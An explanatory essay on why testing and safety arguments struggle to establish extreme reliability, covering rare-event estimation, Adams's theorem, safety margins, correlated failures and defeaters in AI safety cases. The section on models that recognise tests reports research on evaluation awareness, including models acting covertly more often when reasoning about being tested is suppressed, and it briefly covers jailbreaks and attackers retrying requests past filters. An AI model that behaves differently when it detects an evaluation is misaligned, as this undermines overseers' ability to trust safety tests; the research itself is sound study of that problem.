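Statisticians can sometimes estimate rates too small to observe directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes breaking a rare event into stages and multiplying the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. Three probabilities of one in 1,000 would give one in a billion, and a tester can estimate each of the three with a few thousand samples.

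These methods also make assumptions. One technique transforms a model's internal activity into uncorrelated components, but these may still depend on one another, which mainly leads to overestimates for rare events. The paper also warns that jailbreaks, inputs written to get around a model's restrictions, can make rare failures much more common. An estimate for ordinary inputs does not apply to jailbreaks.

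### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers met this limit long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure over a ten-hour mission must be 10⁻⁹, which means an average time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

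Engineers may not save enough time by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating the trend in failure rates. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, that program would become reliable enough after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

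Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In tests of one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

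They also calculate what somebody with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another *t*₀ hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure has to observe a billion such hours first, unless they already had strong reasons to trust the system.

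A good development method is one such reason, but Littlewood and Strigini find that its record usually supports only a modest claim. If a method has succeeded in all *n* projects so far, and we knew nothing about its success rate beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

The obstacle is the number of tests, not the hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that handles one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing. They add that such a system would rarely count as real-time. Aircraft controls handle at least ten inputs a second.

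Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate, that engineers can now simulate very large numbers of tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the "oracle", the means of deciding if each answer is correct, can be trusted. Someone who runs a billion simulated tests but is only 99% sure of the simulator cannot be 99.9% sure of the result from those tests alone. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal limit, although other authors attribute figures to them such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much anyone can establish depends on the system, the evidence and what is known about similar systems.

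### Models that recognise tests

AI developers face a further problem because a language model can look for signs that a conversation is a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the tests are not representative, and 3/*n* is not an upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The models judged 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families.

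These results show what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues cite earlier reports on that. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from real ones, with some errors, from the model's internal activity.

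It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments in which researchers altered the model's awareness of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which models acted covertly more often when experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a similar experiment, in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

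However, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at the first without doing the second. The experiments show that awareness of being tested can change a safety result, but they do not give developers a standard correction for their own tests.

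She can still work out how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a conversation as real, and it identifies 8,000 of her 10,000 tests as tests. Only the other 2,000 could have revealed the problem, so the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate in conversations it classifies as real rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. Those 2,000 may also be a poor sample of real use, since the most dangerous situations are often the hardest to stage convincingly. If the model identifies all 10,000 tests, the clean record sets no limit on that rate, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

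A test can also overstate the danger. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it has detected that its actions in the simulation have no consequences.

A developer therefore has to list "the model behaves in these tests as it does in real use" among her assumptions and find evidence for it. She can make the tests harder to recognise, or adjust the model's internal activity during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Hua and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a model they had trained to act differently when it recognised a test, and that the model then behaved as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals. Because the researchers had created the difference in behaviour themselves, their success is only modest evidence that the method would work on a difference that arises in ordinary training.

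Without good evidence for that assumption, an evaluator may have to withhold a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

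## The number of assumptions and the value of backup arguments

An author may be 95% sure of each assumption and still have little reason to trust her conclusion, because her argument depends on all of them being true. Under Demski's third test, an argument should therefore rest on as few assumptions as possible. An extra assumption weakens the argument more if it is doubtful and less if it tends to fail together with the others.

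### Adding up the doubts

The doubt in a claim is one minus the probability that it is true, so an assumption at 95% has a doubt of 5%. Adams's theorem, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, says that in a valid argument the doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in the premises:

doubt(*C*) ≤ doubt(*A*₁) + doubt(*A*₂) + … + doubt(*A*ₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966. The proof is short:

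1. In a valid argument, the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are true. So whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false.
2. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
3. The probability that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The sum can only be too large, because it counts a case twice when two of the things happen together.

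The proof doesn't require the premises to be independent, which is useful because authors rarely know how their assumptions are related.

Suppose an argument has ten assumptions, each with a 95% probability of being true. Their chances of being false add up to 50%, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 50%. The probability that all ten assumptions hold is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if they are independent, 95% if they are always either all true or all false, and 50% if no two can be false at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem's limit is the best possible as long as the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. An author who wants a higher figure has to know something about how the assumptions are related.

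The theorem sets only an upper limit on how doubtful a conclusion can be. A conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For instance, the baker's knife may have had peanut on it but left none in the cake.

The same arithmetic underlies the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. A historian writes a book that makes 1,000 claims. She has checked each one, but in the preface she apologises for the errors that surely remain. She believes every claim in the book and also believes that at least one is false, and both beliefs seem reasonable. If she is 99.9% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, the chance that the whole book is correct is only 37%. Her doubts add up to 100%, so the theorem's lower bound on that chance is zero.

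Someone who believes each assumption in a safety argument may still have reason to expect that at least one is false, just as a historian who believes every claim in a book can expect it to contain an error. The error matters more in a safety argument, because one false assumption can ruin the argument, while one wrong date rarely ruins a history book.

In the related lottery paradox, somebody is 99.9% sure that each of 1,000 tickets will lose, yet knows that one of them will win. The 0.1% doubts about each ticket don't overlap, so they add up to 100%. In 1975 Adams and Levine pointed out that such examples need many premises. If a conclusion follows from two premises that are each 99.9% certain, the doubt about it can't exceed 0.2%.

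If an author doesn't know how her doubts about the assumptions overlap, she can claim less than one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe only if those doubts add up to less than 0.1%. With ten assumptions, she needs an average confidence of more than 99.99% in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studied a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which the argument depended on every claim and treated the claims as independent. The paper conjectures that reaching high enough confidence in the individual claims would be very challenging, especially for claims that require judgements about the future. It predicts more difficulty when assessors consider the whole case. All these figures apply only if the argument is valid, so any doubt about the reasoning adds to the total.

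### Why the raw count misleads

An author could halve her list of assumptions by joining them in pairs with "and". "The lock works and the guard is awake" is one sentence, but it can fail in the same ways as the two it replaced. If we preferred the argument with fewer assumptions, we would also choose one that rests on a single assumption with an 80% chance of being true over one that rests on four with a 99% chance each, although all four are true with a probability of at least 96%. Yudkowsky accepts this point in the MIRI dialogue, where Coral says that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

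The third test makes more sense if it requires the smallest total doubt. Suppose an argument has five assumptions with doubts of 8%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, which add up to 10%. Removing the four least doubtful assumptions cuts the count from five to one, but only lowers the total doubt to 8%. Halving the largest doubt instead lowers the total to 6%, even though the count stays at five.

The number of assumptions is still useful as a warning, because people are bad at estimating small doubts. Someone who writes "99%" beside an assumption has seldom measured it, and the right figure may be 97%. Making that error in each of four assumptions would raise the total doubt from 4% to 12%. Making it in each of forty would raise the total from 40% to 120%, and the theorem would no longer give any assurance.

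### Removing an assumption instead of guarding it

The best way to deal with a doubtful assumption is to stop depending on it, which is different from adding protection. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two designs for a password file. One adds protection by encrypting the file and hiding the keys elsewhere on the disk, and the other removes the dependence by storing only one-way hashes.

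Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker finds a way to read the whole disk this year. The file and the seven hidden keys are all on that disk, so his chance of getting past all of them is also about 10%. If they were independent obstacles, and he had a 10% chance of getting past each, he would succeed once in 100 million attempts. The hidden keys may even raise the risk, because each hiding place needs its own special code, and Coral warns that the code written to hide the fourth key may contain the bug that exposes the disk. If each of the seven pieces of code adds one percentage point, the total could reach 17%.

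If the owner stores hashes instead, and is 99.9% sure that nobody can recover a password from its hash, she has only 0.1% doubt that the passwords are safe even if the file leaks. If she also makes the file hard to read, an attacker has to get past that protection and then defeat the hash. If the two are independent, his chance of getting a password falls to 0.01%. The main argument no longer assumes that nobody can read the file, and that claim is now a backup.

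Coral also "salts" the hashes in case a user has chosen a weak password. Salting mixes a different random value into each password before hashing it, so an attacker has to test his guesses against each user separately.

An author can test whether a change has removed an assumption or only guarded it by supposing that the assumption is false and checking whether the argument still works. For example, if an attacker can read the disk, the argument for the seven keys fails but the argument for hashing still works.

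### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a long list of probabilities. Their standard example, described in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

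Several mistakes can make such a product too small. The probability of each stage should be conditional on success at all the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first believed, but people find it hard to account for this when they only imagine the four successes. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates at the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. Because people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, a sceptic can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should use the method.

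Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He said that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded. But he noted that people often estimate how many prospects will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure.

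*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue, applies the objection to a pessimistic argument about AI. One character says that two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful to correct, and that people won't solve all the resulting problems on the first try. The other replies that if the right probability for some claim is 90%, and somebody divides the claim into 24 independent parts, each part needs a probability of 99.6%. Somebody who is reluctant to go above 95% for each part will get 29% for the whole claim. By similar reasoning, people could never have built a program that makes attractive pictures, because they would have had to solve separate problems for hands, birds and colours. Such programs exist because these problems are not independent.

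One commenter on the dialogue noted that multiplying conditional probabilities is always correct:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*) × P(*C*, given *A* and *B*).

Any mistake is in the numbers or in treating an optional stage as necessary. The commenter added that earlier successes do not always justify optimism. A team that noticed each of three problems only after it had occurred will probably not prevent the fourth, and deserves less trust than a team that prevented all three in advance.

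Whether the objection applies to a safety argument depends on what someone infers from the numbers. Suppose a critic finds 24 assumptions in a developer's argument, gives each a 95% chance of being true, and concludes that there is a 71% chance of catastrophe. The critic has committed the fallacy, because the assumptions may tend to be true together and the system may be safe even if some of them are false. To defend the figure, the critic would have to show that safety requires every assumption, that each probability is conditional on the others, and that a failure would be catastrophic.

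The critic is right if he claims only that the developer has not justified 90% confidence. If each of 24 assumptions has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The developer can reply that her assumptions hold or fail together, but she needs separate evidence for that.

### The safety margin

A second argument that doesn't need the same assumptions can also make a conclusion less doubtful. In a footnote to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests measuring this with a "safety margin", the number of assumptions that can fail while still leaving a complete argument for safety. His example has three assumptions and three arguments, each of which uses a different pair of assumptions. If any one assumption fails, one argument remains, so the safety margin is one. A single argument that needs all its assumptions has a margin of zero.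 Demski would be glad to have even that for an AI safety measure, if the argument were a confident one.

Imagine a leaking ferry with three pumps, any two of which can keep it afloat. Each pump has a 90% chance of working through the crossing, independently of the others. If the ferry needed all three, it would stay afloat with a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%. Since it needs only two, we add the three ways in which exactly one pump can fail:

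0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

The spare pump has reduced the doubt from 27.1% to 2.8%. But suppose all three pumps run on fuel from the same tank, and there is a 5% chance of a common-cause failure in which contaminated fuel stops them all. Each pump still has a 90% chance of working overall if it works 94.7% of the time when the fuel is clean. The chance that at least two work is then 94.2%, so the doubt has roughly doubled to 5.8%.

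Other links between the failures give other results, even though each pump works 90% of the time in every row:

| How the pumps fail | All three work | At least two work |
|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 70% | 100% |
| Independently | 72.9% | 97.2% |
| Independently, except for a 5% common cause | 80.8% | 94.2% |
| Always exactly two at once | 85% | 85% |
| Always all three at once | 90% | 90% |

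When assumptions share a common cause of failure, their failures overlap, which helps an argument that needs all of them but makes backups less valuable. If there is a 5% risk that the fuel is contaminated, adding more pumps to the same tank cannot bring the doubt below 5%. Reducing that risk to 1% would raise the ferry's chance to 96.7%, if each pump still worked 90% of the time.

If we don't know whether the pumps tend to fail together, we can guarantee only that the ferry stays afloat on at least 85% of crossings. An average of 0.3 pumps fail per crossing, and the ferry sinks only when at least two fail. That can happen on at most 15% of crossings, because otherwise the average would be higher. In general, an argument with a safety margin of *m* fails only if at least *m* + 1 assumptions fail, so its doubt is at most the total doubt divided by *m* + 1. A margin of one is therefore guaranteed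 only to halve this limit. To get from 85% to 97.2%, the ferry's owner has to assume that the pumps fail independently, and she should include this in her list of assumptions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger form of Adams's theorem that gives each premise a weight. A premise the argument cannot do without has a weight of 1. If the argument fails only when the premise and at least one other are missing, the weight is ½, and so on. In the entry's example, the premises are *p*, *q* and *r*, and the conclusion is "*p*, and either *q* or *r*". The doubt in *p* is 1/11 and the doubts in *q* and *r* are 2/11 each, which add up to 5/11. Since *q* and *r* can replace each other, each has a weight of ½, and the limit on the doubt in the conclusion falls to 3/11.

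This argument still has a safety margin of zero, because nothing can replace *p*. Strictly speaking, the ferry example also has a margin of zero, because all three arguments for the ferry's safety assume that two pumps are enough. If the leak is larger than the crew believes, all three fail. Authors can easily miss such a premise because it isn't specific to any one backup.

Demski warns that people can inflate the safety margin by lowering their standards. A paper could then claim a margin of six even though none of its arguments would convince a careful reader. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the related error of making something look probable by listing many ways it could happen. If five independent arguments each have a 50% chance of being right, there is a 97% chance that at least one is. But if the author chose 50% only because it seemed modest, and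 the true figure is 20%, that chance falls to 67%.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification. The computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

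*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of another, heavily tested program.

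Of the students' 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But several programs often failed on the same input, and on some inputs eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of eight or more failing together at any point in a million tests would have been less than one in 5,000, even if each had failed on 1% of inputs, which is more than any of them actually did. Knight and Leveson, as quoted by the blogger Ganssle, rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

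Programmers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had caused them the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program independently fails on a tenth of those, and that no program fails on an easy input. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs. A second program is still worth having, since joint failures are a tenth as common as failures of a single program, but assuming independence greatly overstates its value.

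The experiment used students and a single problem, so its exact numbers may not apply to other projects. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that these critics had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and allow for linked errors when calculating reliability.

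Testing cannot easily settle whether a particular pair of programs is independent, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. If two independent programs each fail on one in 100,000 inputs, they would fail together on one in ten billion. Under the 3/*n* rule for clean test records, confirming that figure would take 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

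Engineers can sometimes use a second version of a program only to detect disagreement, without having to determine which version is right. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself, and the aircraft could continue and land without it. This approach still fails if both programs make the same mistake, and it works only where shutting the system down is safe.

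Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. If one model writes all the versions, its tendencies and the gaps in its training data are obvious possible causes of shared failures. A developer who relies on a vote among the versions should measure how often they fail together as well as how often each one fails.

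### Arguments with several legs

Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* describes how safety engineers apply the same idea to arguments. They support one claim with several arguments, called "legs", each with its own evidence and assumptions. One British defence standard suggested using a proof that the software is correct as one leg and statistical tests as another.

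In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a mathematical model of two arguments for the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The first argument was that the system had passed all its tests, and the second was that engineers had proved it met its specification. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof reduced doubt about the claim to a third of what it had been with the tests alone.

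If a safety argument had two independent legs, such as testing and a proof, and each gave 90% confidence, together they would give 99%. Littlewood and Wright warn against assuming this independence. The tests depend on the oracle that judges the system's answers, and the proof depends on the specification, so somebody who misunderstood what the system should do could get both the oracle and the specification wrong. The evidence can also link the legs, because a single failure during testing would refute the proof's conclusion that the system never fails.

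They also found that a completely successful second leg can reduce confidence. To illustrate one way this could happen, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 projects have a specification so lax that any system satisfies it, and that the testers take their oracle from the specification. Suppose also that 80% of the systems are safe, whether or not the specification is lax.

- Of the 9,000 systems with a good specification, all 7,200 safe ones pass the tests, and so do 5% of the unsafe ones, which is 90 systems.
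- All 1,000 systems with a lax specification pass, including 200 unsafe ones.

Of the 8,290 systems that pass the tests, 290 are unsafe, which leaves a doubt of 3.5%. The engineers then try to prove that each of these systems meets its specification. Such proofs are difficult. With a good specification, they succeed for 20% of the safe systems and, through errors, for 10% of the unsafe ones, so 1,440 safe systems and 9 unsafe ones pass. With a lax specification, the proofs always succeed. In total, 2,449 systems pass both checks and 209 of them are unsafe, so the doubt is now 8.5%. It rises because a successful proof is a sign that the specification may be lax, which would make the tests worthless as well.

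The paper does not claim that this happens when real experts judge real systems. But its result means that someone writing a safety case cannot assume that adding favourable evidence improves her case. She has to ask what else could have produced that evidence. Backup arguments are most useful when their assumptions have as little in common as possible. If both legs rely on the same specification, reviewing the specification may do more good than adding a third leg.

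*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might also improve safety cases for AI systems. These sub-arguments could share assumptions too. For instance, a developer might test a model for dangerous abilities and separately monitor what it does in use. If another AI system with the same blind spots as the model judges both sets of results, the developer has fewer independent arguments than she thinks.

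### Breadth-first plans for AI

Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, applies this reasoning to plans for the development of AI as a whole. He calls a plan "depth-first" if it consists of a chain of steps, each of which needs its own condition to hold. His example is a safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which he considers the best from any leading AI company that he knows of. He lists eight conditions it depends on, including these:

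- AI abilities improve at a fairly predictable pace.
- Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to develop protections.
- Tests can reveal dangerous abilities where they exist.
- Google will devote enough computing power to safety research when it could do something more profitable with it.

If eight conditions each have a 90% probability and are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 43%. Without independence, it is still at least 20% by Adams's theorem. Dickens does not give probabilities himself. He says that some of the conditions seem likely, but also that the plan depends on many more than eight. As with the multiple-stage fallacy, a low figure would mean only that the plan gives little assurance, not that survival is unlikely.

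Dickens wants companies to publish "breadth-first" plans that cover what they will do if a step fails. In his outline, action X works if condition A holds, action Y works even if A is false but needs condition B, and action Z works if both A and B are false but needs condition C. Such a plan still works if any two conditions fail, so its safety margin is two. He says Google's plan has a little breadth because it includes a second line of defence in case a model turns out to be misaligned. The broadest published plan he knows of is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four possible futures and how each could end well. He suggests that governments should require companies to plan for a list of scenarios, such as different speeds of AI progress.

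If A, B and C each have a 50% chance of holding and are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one holds. This is much better than 50%, but not reassuring when failure could mean human extinction. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. For example, each may require the people in charge to take the danger seriously soon enough. If there is a 20% chance that they do not, and all three conditions then fail, the chance that at least one holds falls to about 76%, even if each still has a 50% chance overall.

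The outline also assumes that X, Y and Z do not interfere with each other. Three programmes may compete for the same researchers and money, or X may use up the time that Y needs. If Y starts only after X fails, somebody has to notice the failure in time to start Y. An author could add these conditions to the plan and look for any that all three actions share. Dickens says that breadth-first plans would make the largest gaps easier to find, and he agrees in a footnote that the joint probability of the conditions matters rather than their number.

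### When weak defences add up

Yudkowsky is more sceptical about collecting defences that might each fail. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral describes somebody who knows no cryptography, invents twenty clever-looking codes and applies them all in turn, sure that an attacker will fail to break at least one. An intern at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, breaks the result in an afternoon.

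The same inexperienced person devised all twenty codes, and an intern who knows the standard methods of attack can probably break any of them. The designer's inexperience is a common cause of failure, like the fuel in the ferry's tank, and it is almost certainly present. If each code instead had an independent 50% chance of resisting attack, the chance that all twenty would fall would be less than one in a million.

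An attacker can also make backups less useful by trying many requests until one works. Suppose three filters each independently miss one harmful request in 100. A random harmful request has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three, which may be good enough against accidents. An attacker who automatically sends a million varied harmful requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a better chance if they can learn from each refusal.

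Yudkowsky's Coral still approves of additional lines of defence, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give an attacker more to exploit. She also says that a safety-story benefits when its claims are alternatives, so that they don't all have to be true. She advises having one main defence that is supposed to work by itself and adding others in case it fails. Demski would similarly look for one convincing argument first and then try to increase the safety margin.

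This advice is sound where a strong main defence exists, as it does for passwords, but it is less helpful to somebody who has only weak ones. Three smoke detectors that each miss a fifth of fires are better than one, even if their failures are partly linked, and a person with no better detector should install all three. But she cannot multiply the three failure rates and tell her neighbours that a fire has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. If all three detectors miss slow, smouldering fires, and these make up 10% of fires, then she cannot honestly report less than a 10% chance of missing a fire, however many detectors of that kind she buys.

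## Sound steps from assumptions to conclusion

An argument with true assumptions can still reach a false conclusion if one of its steps is bad. Demski's fourth test covers two kinds of step, which go wrong in different ways.

In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If all forty bolts on a footbridge are tight, then the seventeenth bolt is tight. In an inductive step, the premises only make the conclusion probable. If an inspector has tried thirty-nine of the bolts and found them tight, the fortieth is probably tight too. New information can weaken an inductive step but not a deductive one. If the inspector learns that a different crew fitted the last bolt, she has less reason to think it is tight.

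### Natural Language Deductivism

Most safety cases contain both deductive and inductive steps. Natural Language Deductivism is a standard for judging ordinary-language arguments of this kind, and Barrett and colleagues apply it to AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. An argument meets the standard if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step reaches a threshold of probability or credibility that the assessors set in advance. This is stricter than everyday reasoning but less demanding than formal proof, which is impossible for claims about what hackers or company executives will do.

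One recommendation is to use only two rules for the deductive steps, so that they are easy to check. The first lets us combine the claims *A* and *B* into the single claim "*A* and *B*". The second lets us infer *B* from *A* together with "if *A*, then *B*". An author who uses only these rules has to write down every "if … then" claim she relies on, so readers can object to any of them.

The inductive steps mostly come at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports a claim. The assessor should ask how probable the claim is given the evidence, and how much the evidence changed that probability. If she is 92% sure after the tests but was already 90% sure before them, her confidence comes mostly from whatever convinced her earlier, whereas if she started at 20%, it comes mostly from the tests.

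Barrett and colleagues take this method from Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases by the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Once a claim has enough evidence, the method treats it as true for the rest of the argument. This keeps the logic simple but hides the remaining doubts, which by Adams's theorem can add up. The method does not set a confidence threshold for accepting a claim. An author who wants 95% confidence in the conclusion has to set the threshold much higher than 95% or track the doubts through the argument.

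### A gap and the assumption that fills it

One of the paper's examples concerns an AI company that plans to switch off its system if somebody uses it for a new kind of cyberattack. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
2. Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The company takes the system offline within one day of judging that its safety claim is false.
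4. Therefore the system is offline within seven days of the attack.

Line 4 does not follow from the premises, though it looks like simple addition. The staff might finish the update on the sixth day, and the executives might not meet to accept its verdict until the ninth. All three premises would then be true, but the system would still be running after a week.

Barrett and colleagues close the gap with a side-claim, an extra premise that justifies a step. Their side-claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay. The argument is now valid, but it has a fourth assumption, which may be the most doubtful because switching the system off costs the company money. Suppose that each of the first three assumptions has a doubt of 2% and the side-claim has a doubt of 20%. Before the repair, the argument seemed to have at most 6% doubt, but the correct limit was already 26%.

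Another step in the same example has a similar problem. Its premise is that no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and its conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack will not do so over seven days either. This inductive step depends on the side-claim that future attacks will resemble past ones. The two seven-day periods also differ, because the historical one starts at detection, whereas the company's includes the time before detection, when nobody is limiting the damage. The paper presents the example as a hypothetical sketch and does not claim that the argument is strong.

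An author can make any argument valid by adding "if all of the above is true, the system is safe", but the whole difficulty then lies in an assumption that nobody knows how to check. A good side-claim covers only the gap between the existing assumptions and the conclusion. One such claim is "The executives will accept the update's verdict on the day they receive it", which a reviewer can investigate, for example by reading the company's rules on who may order a shutdown.

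### Defeaters

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step a defeater. Suppose the company supports line 3 with a drill in which its staff took the system offline in six hours. Three kinds of defeater could apply:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. In a real emergency last year, the shutdown took three days.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Nobody timed the drill, and the figure of six hours is a manager's guess.
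- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The staff knew the date of the drill and had prepared for it.

Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because the evidence may be accurate and the claim true. For example, a drill announced in advance gives little evidence of what would happen without warning.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record defeaters inside a safety case. A defeater can start as a reviewer's vague worry that something is missing. Until someone resolves it, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the conclusion. If the worry is right, the developers have to change the argument or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a small remaining risk. If it is mistaken, they can keep an explanation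 of why in the safety case for later readers who have the same worry.

A reply to a defeater may itself be open to attack. The company might answer that only one manager knew the date of the drill, and a reviewer might then find an email in which he told everybody. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that each reply must add a new consideration. Otherwise the two sides only take turns asserting and denying the original claim.

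They want developers to look for defeaters deliberately, because people who write a safety case tend to notice whatever supports it. Barrett and colleagues would add outside reviewers whose job is to find faults, and they cite a case in which outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. This works only if the two sides have different blind spots, because neither will correct an error they share.

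Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which the author lists the ways a claim could be false, called defeaters, and refutes each one. To argue that a tent will keep its owner dry, the author would rule out torn fabric, an open seam, a broken zip and water from below. Logically, this is the same as an ordinary argument with four premises, such as "the fabric is not torn", plus the side-claim that nothing else could let water in. The advantage is practical, because somebody who asks how a tent could leak may think of the groundsheet sooner than somebody who asks why it is waterproof.

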